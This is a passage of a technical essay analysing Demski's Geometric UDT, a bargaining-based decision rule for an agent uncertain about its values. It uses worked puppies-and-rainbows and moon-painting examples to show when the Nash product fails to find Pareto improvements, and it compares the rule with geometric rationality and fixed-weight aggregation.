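The agent first divides its prior into hypotheses and calculates the expected utility V_i(π) of each policy π under each hypothesis i. It then needs a disagreement point, or BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). Demski proposes using π_b, the policy an updateful agent would follow. That agent might use evidential decision theory, averaging over the hypotheses weighted by their updated probabilities, or Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis at random according to those probabilities and acts as if it were true.

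Demski says that a hypothesis gets more control as it becomes more probable under both averaging and Thompson sampling, but that the control grows differently. Suppose that, in the local version of the puppies and rainbows story, the evidence raises the probability of puppies only to 0.6. Under averaging, puppies score 0.6 × 90 = 54 and rainbows score 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the agent makes puppies for certain. It switches from all rainbows to all puppies when the probability of puppies passes about 0.53. Under Thompson sampling, the agent makes puppies with probability 0.6.

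The gain under hypothesis i is

g_i(π) = V_i(π) − V_i(π_b),

and the agent adopts the policy with the largest Nash product,

π* = argmax over admissible π of g_1(π) × g_2(π) × … × g_n(π),

where a policy is admissible if none of its gains is negative. From then on it follows that policy whatever it observes. Under each hypothesis it expects at least as much as the updateful policy would have given. This is a guarantee about expectations before the evidence comes in, so the agent can still end up in a situation where the updateful policy would have done better.

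Demski's formula leaves out the restriction to admissible policies. A commenter noticed that without it, the rule can choose a policy that does far worse than the BATNA under two hypotheses, because two losses multiply to a positive number. This happens in the local version of the story. Following the evidence is the BATNA, so its Nash product is zero. Always making puppies or always making rainbows also gives zero. Defying the evidence loses 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis, for a product of (−100) × (−90) = 9,000. Under the formula as written, the machine would make rainbows exactly where people want puppies, and puppies where they want rainbows.

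The problem is easy to assume away, as the commenter thought. Nash considers only the part of the graph where neither person loses, and *Bargaining*, a set of lecture notes, makes this an explicit constraint on the maximization. The constraint has to apply to each hypothesis separately, because any even number of losses gives a positive product. In the local version, the only policy that satisfies the constraint is following the evidence.

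### Puppies, rainbows and a swap

Now take the nosy version of the story. Let s be the total share of rainbows across the two worlds, running from 0 if there are none to 2 if rainbows fill both universes. A policy is worth 100s under the rainbow hypothesis and 90(2 − s) under the puppy hypothesis. The updateful machine follows the evidence, so s = 1 at the BATNA and the gains are

100(s − 1) and 90(1 − s).

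If one hypothesis's gain is positive, the other's is negative. Always making rainbows is therefore inadmissible, as Demski intended. But every admissible policy has s = 1 and gives both hypotheses a gain of zero, so no trade benefits both. Nash's requirement fails, and the agent keeps the updateful policy.

The rule ranks all policies with s = 1 equally, including defying the evidence in both worlds, so it needs a tie-break in favour of the BATNA. If each hypothesis gives even slightly less weight to the other world than to its own, following the evidence is the only admissible policy and the tie disappears. Demski's main example therefore shows how the rule protects a hypothesis, but not how two hypotheses can both gain.

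For that, the worlds have to differ in what they produce best. Suppose rainbow-world can yield 100 in rainbows or 180 in puppies, while puppy-world can yield 150 in rainbows or 90 in puppies. Both hypotheses are still fully nosy.

| Policy (swap case) | Utility if rainbows are correct | Utility if puppies are correct | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence (BATNA) | 100 | 90 | 0 and 0 |
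| Always make rainbows | 250 | 0 | 150 and −90 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 270 | −100 and 180 |
| Swap: puppies in rainbow-world, rainbows in puppy-world | 150 | 180 | 50 and 90 |

The swap has a Nash product of 50 × 90 = 4,500, the highest of any policy. If the machine instead keeps a fraction x of rainbow-world for rainbows, the gains become 50 + 100x and 90 − 180x, and their product is 4,500 − 18,000x². If it keeps a fraction y of puppy-world for puppies, the product is 4,500 − 9,000y − 13,500y². Both products are largest when the fraction kept is zero, which is the full swap. Every other policy does worse than one of these under at least one hypothesis and better under neither.

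The arrangement resembles trade between countries that specialize in different goods. It still works if the hypotheses are somewhat less nosy. If each hypothesis places weight k on the other world, some exchange benefits both as long as 150k × 180k > 100 × 90, or k is above about 0.58.

A machine that follows the swap fills puppy-world with rainbows despite conclusive evidence that people there value puppies. This policy does well under a nosy puppy hypothesis, because it would also have filled rainbow-world with puppies. But the guarantee covers only the hypotheses that the designers included. If they included only nosy hypotheses and the people of puppy-world care only about their own world, then by those people's true values the swap is worth 0, compared with 90 for the updateful policy.

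### Probabilities and the choice of hypotheses

The rule so far uses the prior probabilities only to work out the BATNA. Demski also suggests a version that uses them as exponents, so that the agent maximizes

g_1(π)^p_1 × g_2(π)^p_2 × … × g_n(π)^p_n.

If the two hypotheses are equally probable, the machine makes the same choice as before. If the rainbow hypothesis has a probability of three quarters in the swap case, the machine keeps a quarter of rainbow-world for rainbows. The gains are then 75 under the rainbow hypothesis and 45 under the puppy hypothesis, instead of 50 and 90.

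These exponents give more probable hypotheses more influence over the choice, whether the gains are above or below 1. The commenter who noticed the two losses also objected that less probable hypotheses would get more weight when the gains are below 1. If two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and both gains are 0.5, the less probable one does contribute the larger factor, since 0.5^0.1 ≈ 0.93 and 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.54. But the choice depends on how much the product changes when a gain changes. Doubling the gain under the probable hypothesis multiplies the product by 2^0.9 ≈ 1.87, while doubling it under the improbable one multiplies the product by only 2^0.1 ≈ 1.07, whatever the size of the gains. If Demski's formula had multiplied the gains by the probabilities instead, the probabilities would have had no effect, since they would multiply every policy's product by the same constant.

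Demski uses the exponents to make the result depend less on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses. Suppose the designers in the swap case, at even odds, split the rainbow hypothesis into two equally probable ones that differ only in an irrelevant detail. Under the plain rule, the rainbow gain now counts twice, so the machine keeps a sixth of rainbow-world for rainbows, which changes the gains from 50 and 90 to about 67 and 60. With exponents, the two halves have a probability of one quarter each and together count as much as the original hypothesis, so the machine makes the full swap.

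Exponents do not help when the pieces have different interests. Consider an agent with settled values that expects to face Omega's coin flip. If it has just one hypothesis, paying has a positive gain over the updateful policy of refusing, so the agent pays. If it treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses, paying has a negative gain under tails. No exponent can make paying admissible, so the agent refuses. Geometric UDT is fully updateless about whatever varies within a hypothesis, but when the uncertainty is about which hypothesis is correct, it departs from the updateful policy only if no hypothesis loses by it. It would probably be sensible to treat coin flips as uncertainty within each hypothesis and to use separate hypotheses for different values or candidate priors, as in the essay's story about two priors. Demski gives no general rule for deciding which uncertainties to split into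 separate hypotheses.

The division also matters for Lizard World. Demski says that Geometric UDT addresses the problems raised in the 2024 essay, which left open whether bargaining would let an agent mostly ignore the lizards as too greedy. If the lizards rewarded agents for burning down their own houses on Earth, a UDT agent would obey for a large enough reward. A Geometric UDT agent that treats Earth and Lizard World as separate hypotheses would refuse, because obeying would make Earth worse off.

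Demski's lizards reward agents whose policies agree with updateful decision theory, and the updateful policy is the BATNA. Paying Omega on Earth therefore has a negative gain in Lizard World, so a Geometric UDT agent must refuse unless it can make up for that loss in Lizard World some other way. This is true however small the reward and however improbable the lizards, whereas a UDT agent refuses only if the reward is large enough to make up for their improbability. Bargaining prevents the agent from making Earth worse off than the updateful policy would in order to benefit Lizard World, but it also prevents the agent from departing from that policy to benefit Earth if Lizard World would end up worse off.

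### Honest and fair priors

When every gain is positive, the policy Geometric UDT picks maximizes expected utility under a set of weights called the fair prior, which we can calculate from the gains. Geometric UDT does not maximize expected utility under the agent's actual credences, which Demski calls its honest prior.

Let π* be the chosen policy, with gains g_i, and take any other policy π. Consider a lottery that follows π with a small probability ε and π* otherwise. Since all the gains at π* are positive, the lottery is still admissible if ε is small enough. Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and as ε increases from zero, that sum initially changes at the rate

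(V_1(π) − V_1(π*))/g_1 + … + (V_n(π) − V_n(π*))/g_n.

This cannot be positive, or the lottery would have a larger Nash product than π*. So no policy scores higher than π* on the sum of V_i/g_i, which means that π* maximizes a weighted average in which each hypothesis has a weight proportional to 1/g_i. In the version with exponents, the weights are proportional to p_i/g_i.

In the swap case the gains are 50 and 90, so the weights are proportional to 1/50 and 1/90, or about 0.64 for rainbows and 0.36 for puppies. This prior is fair in the sense that the weighted gains, 0.64 × 50 and 0.36 × 90, are both about 32. It is not an estimate of how likely the hypotheses are. If the designers multiplied all the rainbow utilities by 100, the weight on rainbows would fall to about 0.02, but the chosen policy would not change.

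With the honest prior of even odds, a UDT machine would make the swap without any bargaining, because the swap averages 165, compared with 135 for always making puppies and 125 for always making rainbows. The swap has the highest average for any weight on rainbows between 0.375 and about 0.64. UDT and Geometric UDT differ if the honest probability of rainbows is, say, three quarters. A UDT machine then always makes rainbows, which averages 187.5 against 157.5 for the swap but yields nothing under the puppy hypothesis. Geometric UDT without exponents still makes the full swap.

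Demski argues more generally that the chosen policy will be Pareto-optimal, so "complete class" theorems guarantee that it maximizes expected utility under some prior. Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) proved the original result in statistics. It showed that under weak conditions, for any decision procedure there is one that is optimal under some prior and does at least as well whatever the truth is. Demski's earlier *Complete Class* (2018) recommended such theorems as a foundation for expected utility, partly because they connect the decisions of one agent with those of a group.

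*A fungibility theorem* gives a version that applies here. If the achievable lists of utilities form a convex set, any Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the utilities, with no negative weights. In the proof, a flat boundary separates the achievable lists from those that would be better than the policy's under every hypothesis, and the slope of the boundary gives the weights. This proof does not require the gains to be positive, unlike the derivation from the gains.

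Maximizing expected utility under some prior can be a weak property, though. In the swap case, always making rainbows has the same average under the fair prior as the swap, about 161. A UDT machine given the fair prior in place of its own could choose either, and always making rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing. In the nosy version of the original story, the gains are zero, so they give no weights. Weights of about 0.47 on rainbows and 0.53 on puppies make following the evidence optimal, but they make every other policy optimal too, since all policies average about 94.7. The fair prior can show that a policy is consistent with expected utility, but the agent still has to bargain to find that policy.

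### Geometric rationality

Demski named the rule after geometric rationality, an approach developed by Garrabrant, but called the connection a bit weak. According to Demski, Geometric UDT is rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard, while geometric rationality is not. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy a few axioms, the agent acts as though it were maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. One of these, the independence axiom, requires an agent that prefers A to B to also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery that gives B and C with the same probabilities.

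Garrabrant rejects this axiom in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*. A geometrically rational agent has several utility functions, each with a weight. It ranks lotteries by the weighted geometric mean of their expected utilities, found by raising each expected utility to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. Such an agent can strictly prefer a lottery to each of its possible outcomes. For example, outcomes with utilities of (4, 0) and (0, 4) both have a product of 0, but a coin toss between them has expected utilities of (2, 2) and a product of 4.

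Garrabrant's example is a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob more strongly prefers Boston, so between those two cities they would choose Boston. Bob then learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city. If he gets the job, they will move there. If he doesn't, they plan to move to Atlanta, because Bob has already done so well in expectation. This violates the independence axiom, since the chance of California changes their choice between Atlanta and Boston. A bookmaker might hope to profit by waiting until the job falls through and then charging them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. The couple would refuse, because they are updateless about the job and still give weight to the possibility in which Bob got it.

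To compare the couple with Geometric UDT, suppose Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 3, 2 and 2 to Alice and 1, 2 and 10 to Bob, with the two weighted equally. Without California, the product of their utilities is 4 for Boston and 3 for Atlanta. With California, falling back on Atlanta gives expected utilities of 2.2 and 8.2, for a product of about 18.0, and falling back on Boston gives 2 and 8.4, for a product of 16.8. The options with the higher products match the couple's choices in Garrabrant's story, and no lottery between the options has a higher product in either case.

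But their plan also maximizes a weighted sum. The weights 1/2.2 and 1/8.2, scaled to sum to 1, are about 0.79 for Alice and 0.21 for Bob. With these weights, California is worth about 3.7, Atlanta 2.6 and Boston 2, so an ordinary expected-utility maximizer would go to California if it could and to Atlanta otherwise. The couple's violation of independence shows up only when we compare this case with one where California was never an option and the weights would have been equal.

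With exponents, Geometric UDT ranks admissible policies by the same kind of weighted product that Garrabrant uses, with gains in place of utilities, so its ranking also violates the independence axiom. One commenter on *A fungibility theorem* made the general point that a procedure can always choose Pareto-optimal outcomes without maximizing any fixed weighted sum, because different sets of options may need different weights.

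Demski's contrast between the two approaches is therefore too sharp, although the claim about Geometric UDT is correct in a narrower sense. An updateless agent chooses one policy from one set of policies for everything it will ever do, so one set of weights is enough. But those weights depend on which other policies were available, so its designers could not give it a fair prior without first working out the bargain.

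## How opposed hypotheses make a Pareto improvement unpreferred

The formula for the fair prior divides by the gains, so it works only if every gain is positive. In *Geometric UDT*, Demski describes a case where no policy makes every gain positive. If the prior contains utility hypotheses that are "exactly or approximately negative" of others, the rule can be indifferent between a Pareto improvement and the BATNA. A commenter asked whether one conflicting pair would then spoil the whole bargain, even though ignoring the pair would be a Pareto improvement. Demski thought so, barring an error in the reasoning. A Pareto improvement cannot affect the pair, since anything that helped one member would hurt the other. Both members therefore gain zero, which makes the product of all the gains zero.

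The reasoning is correct for exact opposites, and it also extends to several kinds of hypothesis that are not the opposite of anything. Approximate opposites often cause a different problem.

### Why every product is zero

Two hypotheses are opposed if any change of policy that raises expected utility under one lowers it under the other. Because policies include lotteries, two hypotheses can rank a set of policies in opposite orders without being opposed. Suppose three policies score 0, 6 and 10 under one hypothesis and 10, 6 and 0 under the other. A coin toss between the first and third policies scores 5 under each hypothesis, and the middle policy scores 6 under each. If the BATNA is the coin toss, which is what Thompson sampling produces at even odds, then moving to the middle policy raises expected utility by 1 under both hypotheses, so they are not opposed and a bargain between them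 is possible.

If two hypotheses are opposed over lotteries too, one utility function must equal the other multiplied by a negative number, plus a constant. Game theorists have long relied on the same fact about two-player games in which the players' preferences are always reversed. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, trace the claim back to 1957 and mention a 2009 complaint that nobody had written out a proof. They give a general proof, which covers any game where each player's strategies form a convex set and utilities are linear in each player's lotteries. An agent choosing a policy by itself is the special case in which the other player has only one move.

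We can use this result to prove that opposed hypotheses make every product zero. Let hypotheses 1 and 2 be opposed, and let π_b be the BATNA.

1. There are constants a > 0 and b such that V_2(π) = −a V_1(π) + b for every policy π.
2. Subtracting the values at π_b removes b and leaves g_2(π) = −a g_1(π).
3. Dividing the utilities under hypothesis 2 by a does not affect the ranking of policies, and afterwards g_1(π) + g_2(π) = 0.
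4. At an admissible policy neither gain is negative, and two non-negative numbers that sum to zero are both zero.
5. The Nash product contains both gains, so it is zero at every admissible policy, however large the other gains are.
6. The BATNA is admissible and its product is also zero, so it ties with every other admissible policy.

Geometric UDT is therefore indifferent between accepting the Pareto improvement and passing it up, so what the agent does depends on how it breaks ties. The tie-break in favour of the BATNA, which the machine needed in the nosy version of the puppies and rainbows story, makes the agent pass up every improvement here. No other tie-break could do worse, because every admissible policy is at least as good as the BATNA under every hypothesis. Choosing among the tied policies at random would lose nothing in expectation under any hypothesis and might gain under some.

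Using the prior probabilities as exponents does not change this, since zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Two opposed hypotheses with a probability of one in a million each have the same effect as two with a probability of one quarter each. This is odd because hypotheses this improbable otherwise barely affect the weighted product. A gain of 0.001 under a one-in-a-million hypothesis multiplies the product by about 0.99999, while a gain of exactly zero multiplies it by zero.

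### The blocked swap

In the swap case, rainbow-world was better at producing puppies and puppy-world was better at producing rainbows. Both hypotheses were fully nosy, and exchanging the two products produced gains of 50 and 90. We can add two more fully nosy hypotheses, one on which the moon should be blue and one on which it should stay bare. If m is the share of worlds in which the machine paints the moon, a policy is worth m under the blue-moon hypothesis and 1 − m under the bare-moon hypothesis. We assume that the updateful policy paints the moon in half of the worlds and that painting does not change the figures for rainbows and puppies.

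| Policy (blocked swap) | Gains: rainbows, puppies | Gains: blue moon, bare moon | Product | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence, paint in half the worlds (BATNA) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Swap, paint in half the worlds | 50 and 90 | 0 and 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Swap, always paint | 50 and 90 | 0.5 and −0.5 | −1,125 | No |
| Always make puppies, always paint | −100 and 180 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 4,500 | No |

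The swap is a Pareto improvement on the BATNA because it leaves the moon exactly as it was and does much better under both of the other hypotheses. A UDT machine that gave all four hypotheses equal weight would make the swap, because the utilities under the two moon hypotheses always add up to the same amount and so don't affect its choice. Geometric UDT doesn't prefer the swap to doing nothing, because both have a product of zero.

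If the machine followed the commenter's suggestion to ignore the pair by deleting both moon hypotheses, it would make the swap, but it would no longer have any reason to leave the moon alone. If it then painted the moon everywhere, the outcome would be worse under the bare-moon hypothesis, and the change as a whole would not be a Pareto improvement.

The table also shows why the restriction to admissible policies is needed here. Without it, always making puppies and always painting the moon would be a preferred policy, because no policy has a larger product, although leaving the moon bare everywhere does equally well. Under the formula as Demski wrote it, one opposed pair can therefore lead the machine to ruin the outcome for a hypothesis outside the pair.

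A second opposed pair changes the result again. Suppose that two further hypotheses disagree in the same way about melting the ice caps of Mars. If the machine makes the swap, always paints the moon and always melts the ice, the product is

50 × 90 × 0.5 × (−0.5) × 0.5 × (−0.5) = 281.25.

This is the largest product available without the restriction. The machine now makes the beneficial swap, but it also takes away everything one member of each pair had under the BATNA. The choice of which member loses is arbitrary, because settling either question the other way gives the same product.

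Demski says that maximizing the product ensures a Pareto-optimal policy. The blocked swap is a counterexample if the machine breaks ties in favour of the BATNA, because the swap is then a Pareto improvement on the machine's policy. Demski goes on to infer from Pareto-optimality that the policy maximizes expected utility under some prior, which no longer follows either. Such a prior still exists, but it is a strange one that gives no weight to rainbows or puppies, the two hypotheses the machine could have helped, because any positive weight on either would make the swap better than the BATNA. It has to divide all its weight equally between the two moon hypotheses, and the machine's policy maximizes expected utility under it only because every policy has the same expected utility.

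The opposed hypotheses can also care about the things the others are trading. Suppose we replace the moon hypotheses with one under which puppies are exactly as bad as they are good under the puppy hypothesis. The full swap is no longer a Pareto improvement, because its extra puppies give a gain of −90 under the new hypothesis. But the machine could use half of rainbow-world for puppies and everything else for rainbows. This would keep puppies at their BATNA value of 90 and raise rainbows from 100 to 50 + 150 = 200. Geometric UDT would be indifferent to this Pareto improvement.

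### Exactly when the rule misses an improvement

Bargaining theorists rarely encounter this problem because, like Nash and Roth, they usually assume that everyone can gain. In *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game*, Vazirani (2010) calls a bargaining problem infeasible if no available outcome gives every party strictly more than it would get from disagreement, and says that most game theory papers assume feasibility. *One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* (2020) describes the assumption as customary and adopts it.

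*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which treats training a predictor as a bargain between groups of people, also sets aside problems it calls "degenerate", in which every available predictor harms at least one group compared with a baseline. That description would not cover the blocked swap, where bargaining fails even though the swap harms no hypothesis.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives a reason to think that the assumption is not very restrictive. It studies bargains between civilizations that cannot affect one another but may reason alike. A civilization with nothing to gain has no reason to take part, so it can drop out. The rest can all gain at once, because each has an outcome that benefits it and harms nobody, and a lottery over these outcomes benefits them all. This defence works well for civilizations but does not carry over directly to hypotheses.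 Demski includes every hypothesis in the bargain because any of them might be correct, and a hypothesis with nothing to gain may still have a lot to lose.

Suppose that there are finitely many hypotheses and that the agent can use lotteries, so that the available lists of gains form a convex set. Geometric UDT fails when every admissible policy has a product of zero. An admissible policy has a positive product only if all its gains are positive, so this happens exactly when no policy makes every hypothesis strictly better off than the BATNA does, meaning that the BATNA is weakly Pareto-optimal. There are three cases.

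| The BATNA is | Largest Nash product | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not even weakly Pareto-optimal | Positive | The rule picks a Pareto-optimal policy |
| Weakly Pareto-optimal but not Pareto-optimal | Zero | The rule is indifferent to a Pareto improvement |
| Pareto-optimal | Zero | The rule is indifferent, but there is no improvement to miss |

The original nosy story belongs in the bottom row. Its two hypotheses are opposed, but there is no other hypothesis the machine could help. The blocked swap belongs in the middle row.

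A separating hyperplane shows which hypotheses are responsible. Let G be the set of available lists of gains, and let P be the set of all lists in which every entry is positive. Both are convex. If the BATNA is weakly Pareto-optimal, they do not overlap, so a flat boundary separates them. In other words, there are weights w_1, …, w_n, not all zero, and a number c such that the weighted sum

w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + … + w_n g_n

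is at most c for every list in G and at least c for every list in P. None of the weights can be negative, because P contains lists with arbitrarily large entries, and a negative weight would push the sum below c. The number c cannot be positive, because P contains lists with entries as close to zero as we like. It cannot be negative either, because the BATNA belongs to G and all its gains are zero. So c is zero, and no available policy has a positive weighted sum.

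At an admissible policy, every term in the sum is zero or more, and the total is at most zero, so every term must be zero. Any hypothesis with a positive weight therefore has a gain of zero at every admissible policy. The converse is immediate, because a policy with only positive gains would have a positive weighted sum. So whenever the rule fails, the failure can be traced to at least one hypothesis that no admissible policy can help. This result depends on lotteries. If an agent without them could help either of two hypotheses but never both at once, every product would be zero even though each hypothesis could gain at some admissible policy.

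An agent can check before it bargains whether every hypothesis can gain. Vazirani does this for people dividing a stock of goods, using a linear program whose optimal value is positive exactly when everyone can gain. If the value is not positive, the solution to the dual problem proves that the bargain is infeasible. For an agent whose policies are lotteries over a finite list, the corresponding program finds the policy that maximizes the smallest gain across hypotheses. If that gain is positive, Geometric UDT works as intended. If it is zero, the dual supplies a set of weights w_i. In the blocked swap, the weights are one half for each moon hypothesis and zero for rainbows and puppies, which shows that the conflict is between the two moon hypotheses.

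The check matters more for an agent that computes the Nash solution in the usual way, by maximizing a sum of logarithms instead of the product. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so in the blocked swap this agent's objective has no value at any admissible policy, whereas with the product the policies tie.

### Hypotheses that block without an opposite

Any hypothesis that already has its highest possible utility under the BATNA blocks every trade between the others. Suppose we add to the swap case a local hypothesis on which people value only the daisies in daisy-world. If the machine can tell for certain that it is in daisy-world, the updateful policy fills that world with daisies, and no policy can do better under this hypothesis. The swap between rainbows and puppies does not change daisy-world, so the gains under the three hypotheses are 50, 90 and 0, and their product is zero.

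This is probably a more serious problem than opposed pairs, because the daisy hypothesis is the kind that was supposed to be harmless. It is not nosy, it conflicts with nothing in the swap, and ordinary value learning already serves it perfectly. Demski introduced bargaining to handle nosy hypotheses, but if even one hypothesis is local and the machine can identify its world with certainty, the Nash product no longer yields trades between nosy hypotheses. The daisy hypothesis has this effect even without an opposite, and its weight in the separating sum is 1.

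A hypothesis that assigns the same utility to every available policy has the same effect, because every gain under it is zero. Examples are the hypothesis that nothing matters and the hypothesis that what matters is something the machine cannot change, such as how people lived in the past. A designer who included such a hypothesis for completeness, even with a tiny probability, would disable the rule.

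Conflict can also run in a circle. Suppose that the machine is mixing paint for the moon and that the BATNA uses a moderate amount each of red, yellow and blue. One hypothesis values red paint and disvalues yellow, another values yellow and disvalues blue, and another values blue and disvalues red, all to the same degree. If the machine changes the amounts by r, y and b, the gains are

r − y, y − b and b − r,

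which always sum to zero. So if none is negative, all are zero. Yet no two of these hypotheses are opposed. More red and less blue, for instance, is an improvement under the red and yellow hypotheses, and only the blue hypothesis suffers. An agent that searched its prior for opposed pairs would find none and would still be unable to bargain.

The circle blocks trade only because the likes and dislikes balance exactly. If a unit of the favoured paint added 1.1 utility under each hypothesis and a unit of the disfavoured paint still subtracted 1, using a little more of all three paints would benefit every hypothesis. If the dislikes were stronger, using less of all three would benefit every hypothesis.

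Several hypotheses may also compete for one resource. Suppose the moon could become an observatory, a quarry or a park, or be divided among them, and each of three hypotheses assigns value to only one of these uses, in proportion to its area. If the hypotheses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the BATNA is Thompson sampling, their expected shares of the moon equal their probabilities. These shares add up to the whole moon, so a larger share for one use means a smaller share for another. The three hypotheses therefore cannot all gain, and this conflict also prevents any trade that other hypotheses might make about something else.

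The assumption that utility is linear in the share matters here. Suppose there are only two uses, at even odds, and utility is instead the square root of the share. Thompson sampling then gives each hypothesis an even chance of the whole moon or none of it, for an expected utility of 0.5. Dividing the moon in half gives each about 0.71, so both gain from replacing the lottery with a definite division. They can also gain if the BATNA leaves part of the moon unused, or if there are several resources and the hypotheses assign them different relative values, as in the swap case.

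### Opposite utilities in separate worlds

Demski describes the flaw using hypotheses that are negatives of each other. For the Nash product, the expected utilities V_i are what must be opposed, and opposite utility functions do not guarantee this. Each V_i is calculated assuming that hypothesis i is correct, so for two local hypotheses the expectations are about different worlds.

Suppose the two moon hypotheses are local and the machine can find out which one is correct. It can then paint the moon blue if people want that and leave it bare otherwise. This policy has the highest possible utility under both hypotheses, even though their utility functions give opposite scores to any moon. There is no conflict, because the machine never has to satisfy both in the same world. A conflict arises only if the machine cannot tell the worlds apart well enough, or if the hypotheses are nosy.

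The bargain still fails even though these hypotheses don't conflict. The updateful policy already paints the moon in the right world, so both hypotheses get their maximum utility under the BATNA. Like the daisy hypothesis, they have nothing to gain, and they block the swap between rainbows and puppies as the nosy versions did.

With weaker evidence, the result depends on which updateful policy serves as the BATNA. Take the two local moon hypotheses by themselves, at even odds, and suppose that the machine sees a signal that is right 80% of the time. An updateful machine that averages over the hypotheses follows the signal, so it makes the right choice with probability 0.8 whichever hypothesis is correct. No policy raises both figures. Under Thompson sampling, the machine follows the signal only 80% of the time, so it makes the right choice with probability

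0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Switching to always following the signal then gains 0.12 under both hypotheses. The pair no longer forces the product to zero, because Thompson sampling was inefficient and left room for improvement under both. An inefficient BATNA can therefore allow bargaining that a better one would prevent.

### Nearly opposed hypotheses

Demski applies the warning to approximate opposites as well as exact ones. To see what happens as two hypotheses come close to being opposed, suppose that the machine has one unit of spare resources, which the BATNA leaves unused. It can spend an amount y on gardens and an amount z on telescopes, with y + z = 1. It can also shift the moon towards blue by an amount x, anywhere from −1 to 1, where a negative x means a barer moon than under the BATNA. One hypothesis values only gardens. The blue-moon hypothesis values only x. The bare-moon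 hypothesis disvalues x to the same degree, but also gives a slight value ε to telescopes. The gains are therefore

- x under the blue-moon hypothesis,
- εz − x under the bare-moon hypothesis,
- y under the garden hypothesis.

If ε is zero, the moon hypotheses are exactly opposed and every admissible policy has a product of zero. If ε is positive, all three hypotheses can gain if the machine builds some telescopes, which helps the bare-moon hypothesis, and paints a little more of the moon, which transfers some of that benefit to the blue-moon hypothesis.

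For a given z, the product x(εz − x) is largest when the machine splits the benefit evenly, so that x = εz/2. The product of the two moon gains is then ε²z²/4, and the machine has to maximize

(ε²/4) × z²(1 − z).

The factor ε²/4 is the same for every policy, so it does not affect the choice. The rest of the product is largest at z = 2/3, so for every ε above zero the machine spends two thirds of its resources on telescopes and one third on gardens. Its gains are ε/3, ε/3 and 1/3.

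With ε = 0.001, utility rises by about 0.0003 under each moon hypothesis, while under the garden hypothesis it falls two thirds short of what it could have been. We can call the gain tiny and the loss large even if utilities under different hypotheses have no common scale, because we can compare each with what is at stake under its own hypothesis. Under the blue-moon hypothesis, the gain from all the telescopes is worth as much as painting an extra 0.0003 of the moon, when up to a whole moon is at stake. Under the garden hypothesis, the loss is two thirds of everything at stake.

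This does not affect the rule's result because the rule does not depend on scale. Dividing the utilities under both moon hypotheses by ε leaves the Nash solution unchanged and turns the problem into dividing one unit among three hypotheses, each of which gains 1/3. The large disagreement about the moon has no influence on the result, since no agreement can settle it in favor of either hypothesis. With k nearly opposed pairs, the garden hypothesis's share falls to 1/(2k + 1), which is less than 5% for ten pairs.

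Using the prior probabilities as exponents helps a lot here, although it didn't help with exact opposites. The share spent on gardens then equals the probability of the garden hypothesis. If that probability is 0.98 and the moon hypotheses have 0.01 each, the machine spends 98% on gardens for every ε above zero. At ε = 0 all admissible policies tie, and a machine that breaks ties in favour of the BATNA spends nothing on gardens.

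This sudden change conflicts with one of the Nash solution's attractions, its continuity. Nash thought that the value of a game to its players should depend continuously on the numbers that describe it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* notes that the Nash solution is continuous and therefore fairly robust to small errors in specifying the problem. But this claim is about bargains from which everyone can gain, and at ε = 0 not everyone can gain.

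No tie-break at ε = 0 could make the solution continuous there. In the version with telescopes, the gains approach 0, 0 and 1/3 as ε shrinks. At ε = 0, spending everything on gardens gives gains of 0, 0 and 1, which is a Pareto improvement on that limit. Suppose instead that the bare-moon hypothesis assigns its slight extra value to gardens, so that its gain is εy − x. The product is then largest when the machine spends everything on gardens, and the gains approach 0, 0 and 1. Both versions become the same problem at ε = 0, so a tie-break could match only one of the two limits.

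Demski's remark about approximate opposites therefore needs refining. When some available policy benefits both members of a nearly opposed pair and every other hypothesis, the rule picks a Pareto-optimal policy rather than being indifferent, though that policy may give most of the resources to hypotheses that hardly benefit from them. When no available policy benefits both members, the remark is correct. Suppose telescopes are slightly bad under the bare-moon hypothesis, so that its gain is −εz − x. The two moon gains then sum to −εz, which is never positive, so no policy makes both gains positive and the pair blocks the bargain just as exact opposites would. Spending everything on gardens is still a Pareto improvement, and the rule is still indifferent to it.

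Limited precision can make the remark true in practice even when both members could gain. In the telescope example, the largest product is ε²/27. If ε is one in a million, that is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, and a machine that treated differences below 10⁻¹² as rounding errors would rank all admissible policies equally. Engineers have had a related difficulty with a method, described by Vazirani, for sharing a wireless channel in mobile networks. It maximized the sum of the logarithms of users' gains over guaranteed minimum rates. The method became unstable because it divided by those gains, which could be very small or even negative during the calculation.

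Exact opposition may be fragile. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models agents who refine their own values as well as their beliefs about the world, and shows that a zero-sum conflict can become one from which both sides benefit when both refine their values in this way. Similarly, two hypotheses that look exactly opposed in a coarse description might share some small interest when described in more detail. In the garden example, if the machine had been breaking ties in favour of the BATNA, discovering such an interest would raise the share for gardens from nothing to a third, with the other two thirds going to telescopes.

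## Other ways to combine uncertain utility functions

Geometric UDT does not make the blocked swap because the two moon hypotheses make every Nash product zero. Most other ways of combining the same four hypotheses would make the swap, but they lose some of the protection that bargaining gives each hypothesis.

### Fixed weights

The simplest alternative is to give each hypothesis a fixed weight and maximize the weighted sum of expected utilities. The usual argument for this is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose the agent wants a single utility function U for comparing policies and lotteries over them. It requires that if one policy is at least as good as another under every hypothesis, U must rank it at least as high. Appel's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* gives the conclusion: U must have the form

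U = b + a_1 V_1 + a_2 V_2 + … + a_n V_n,

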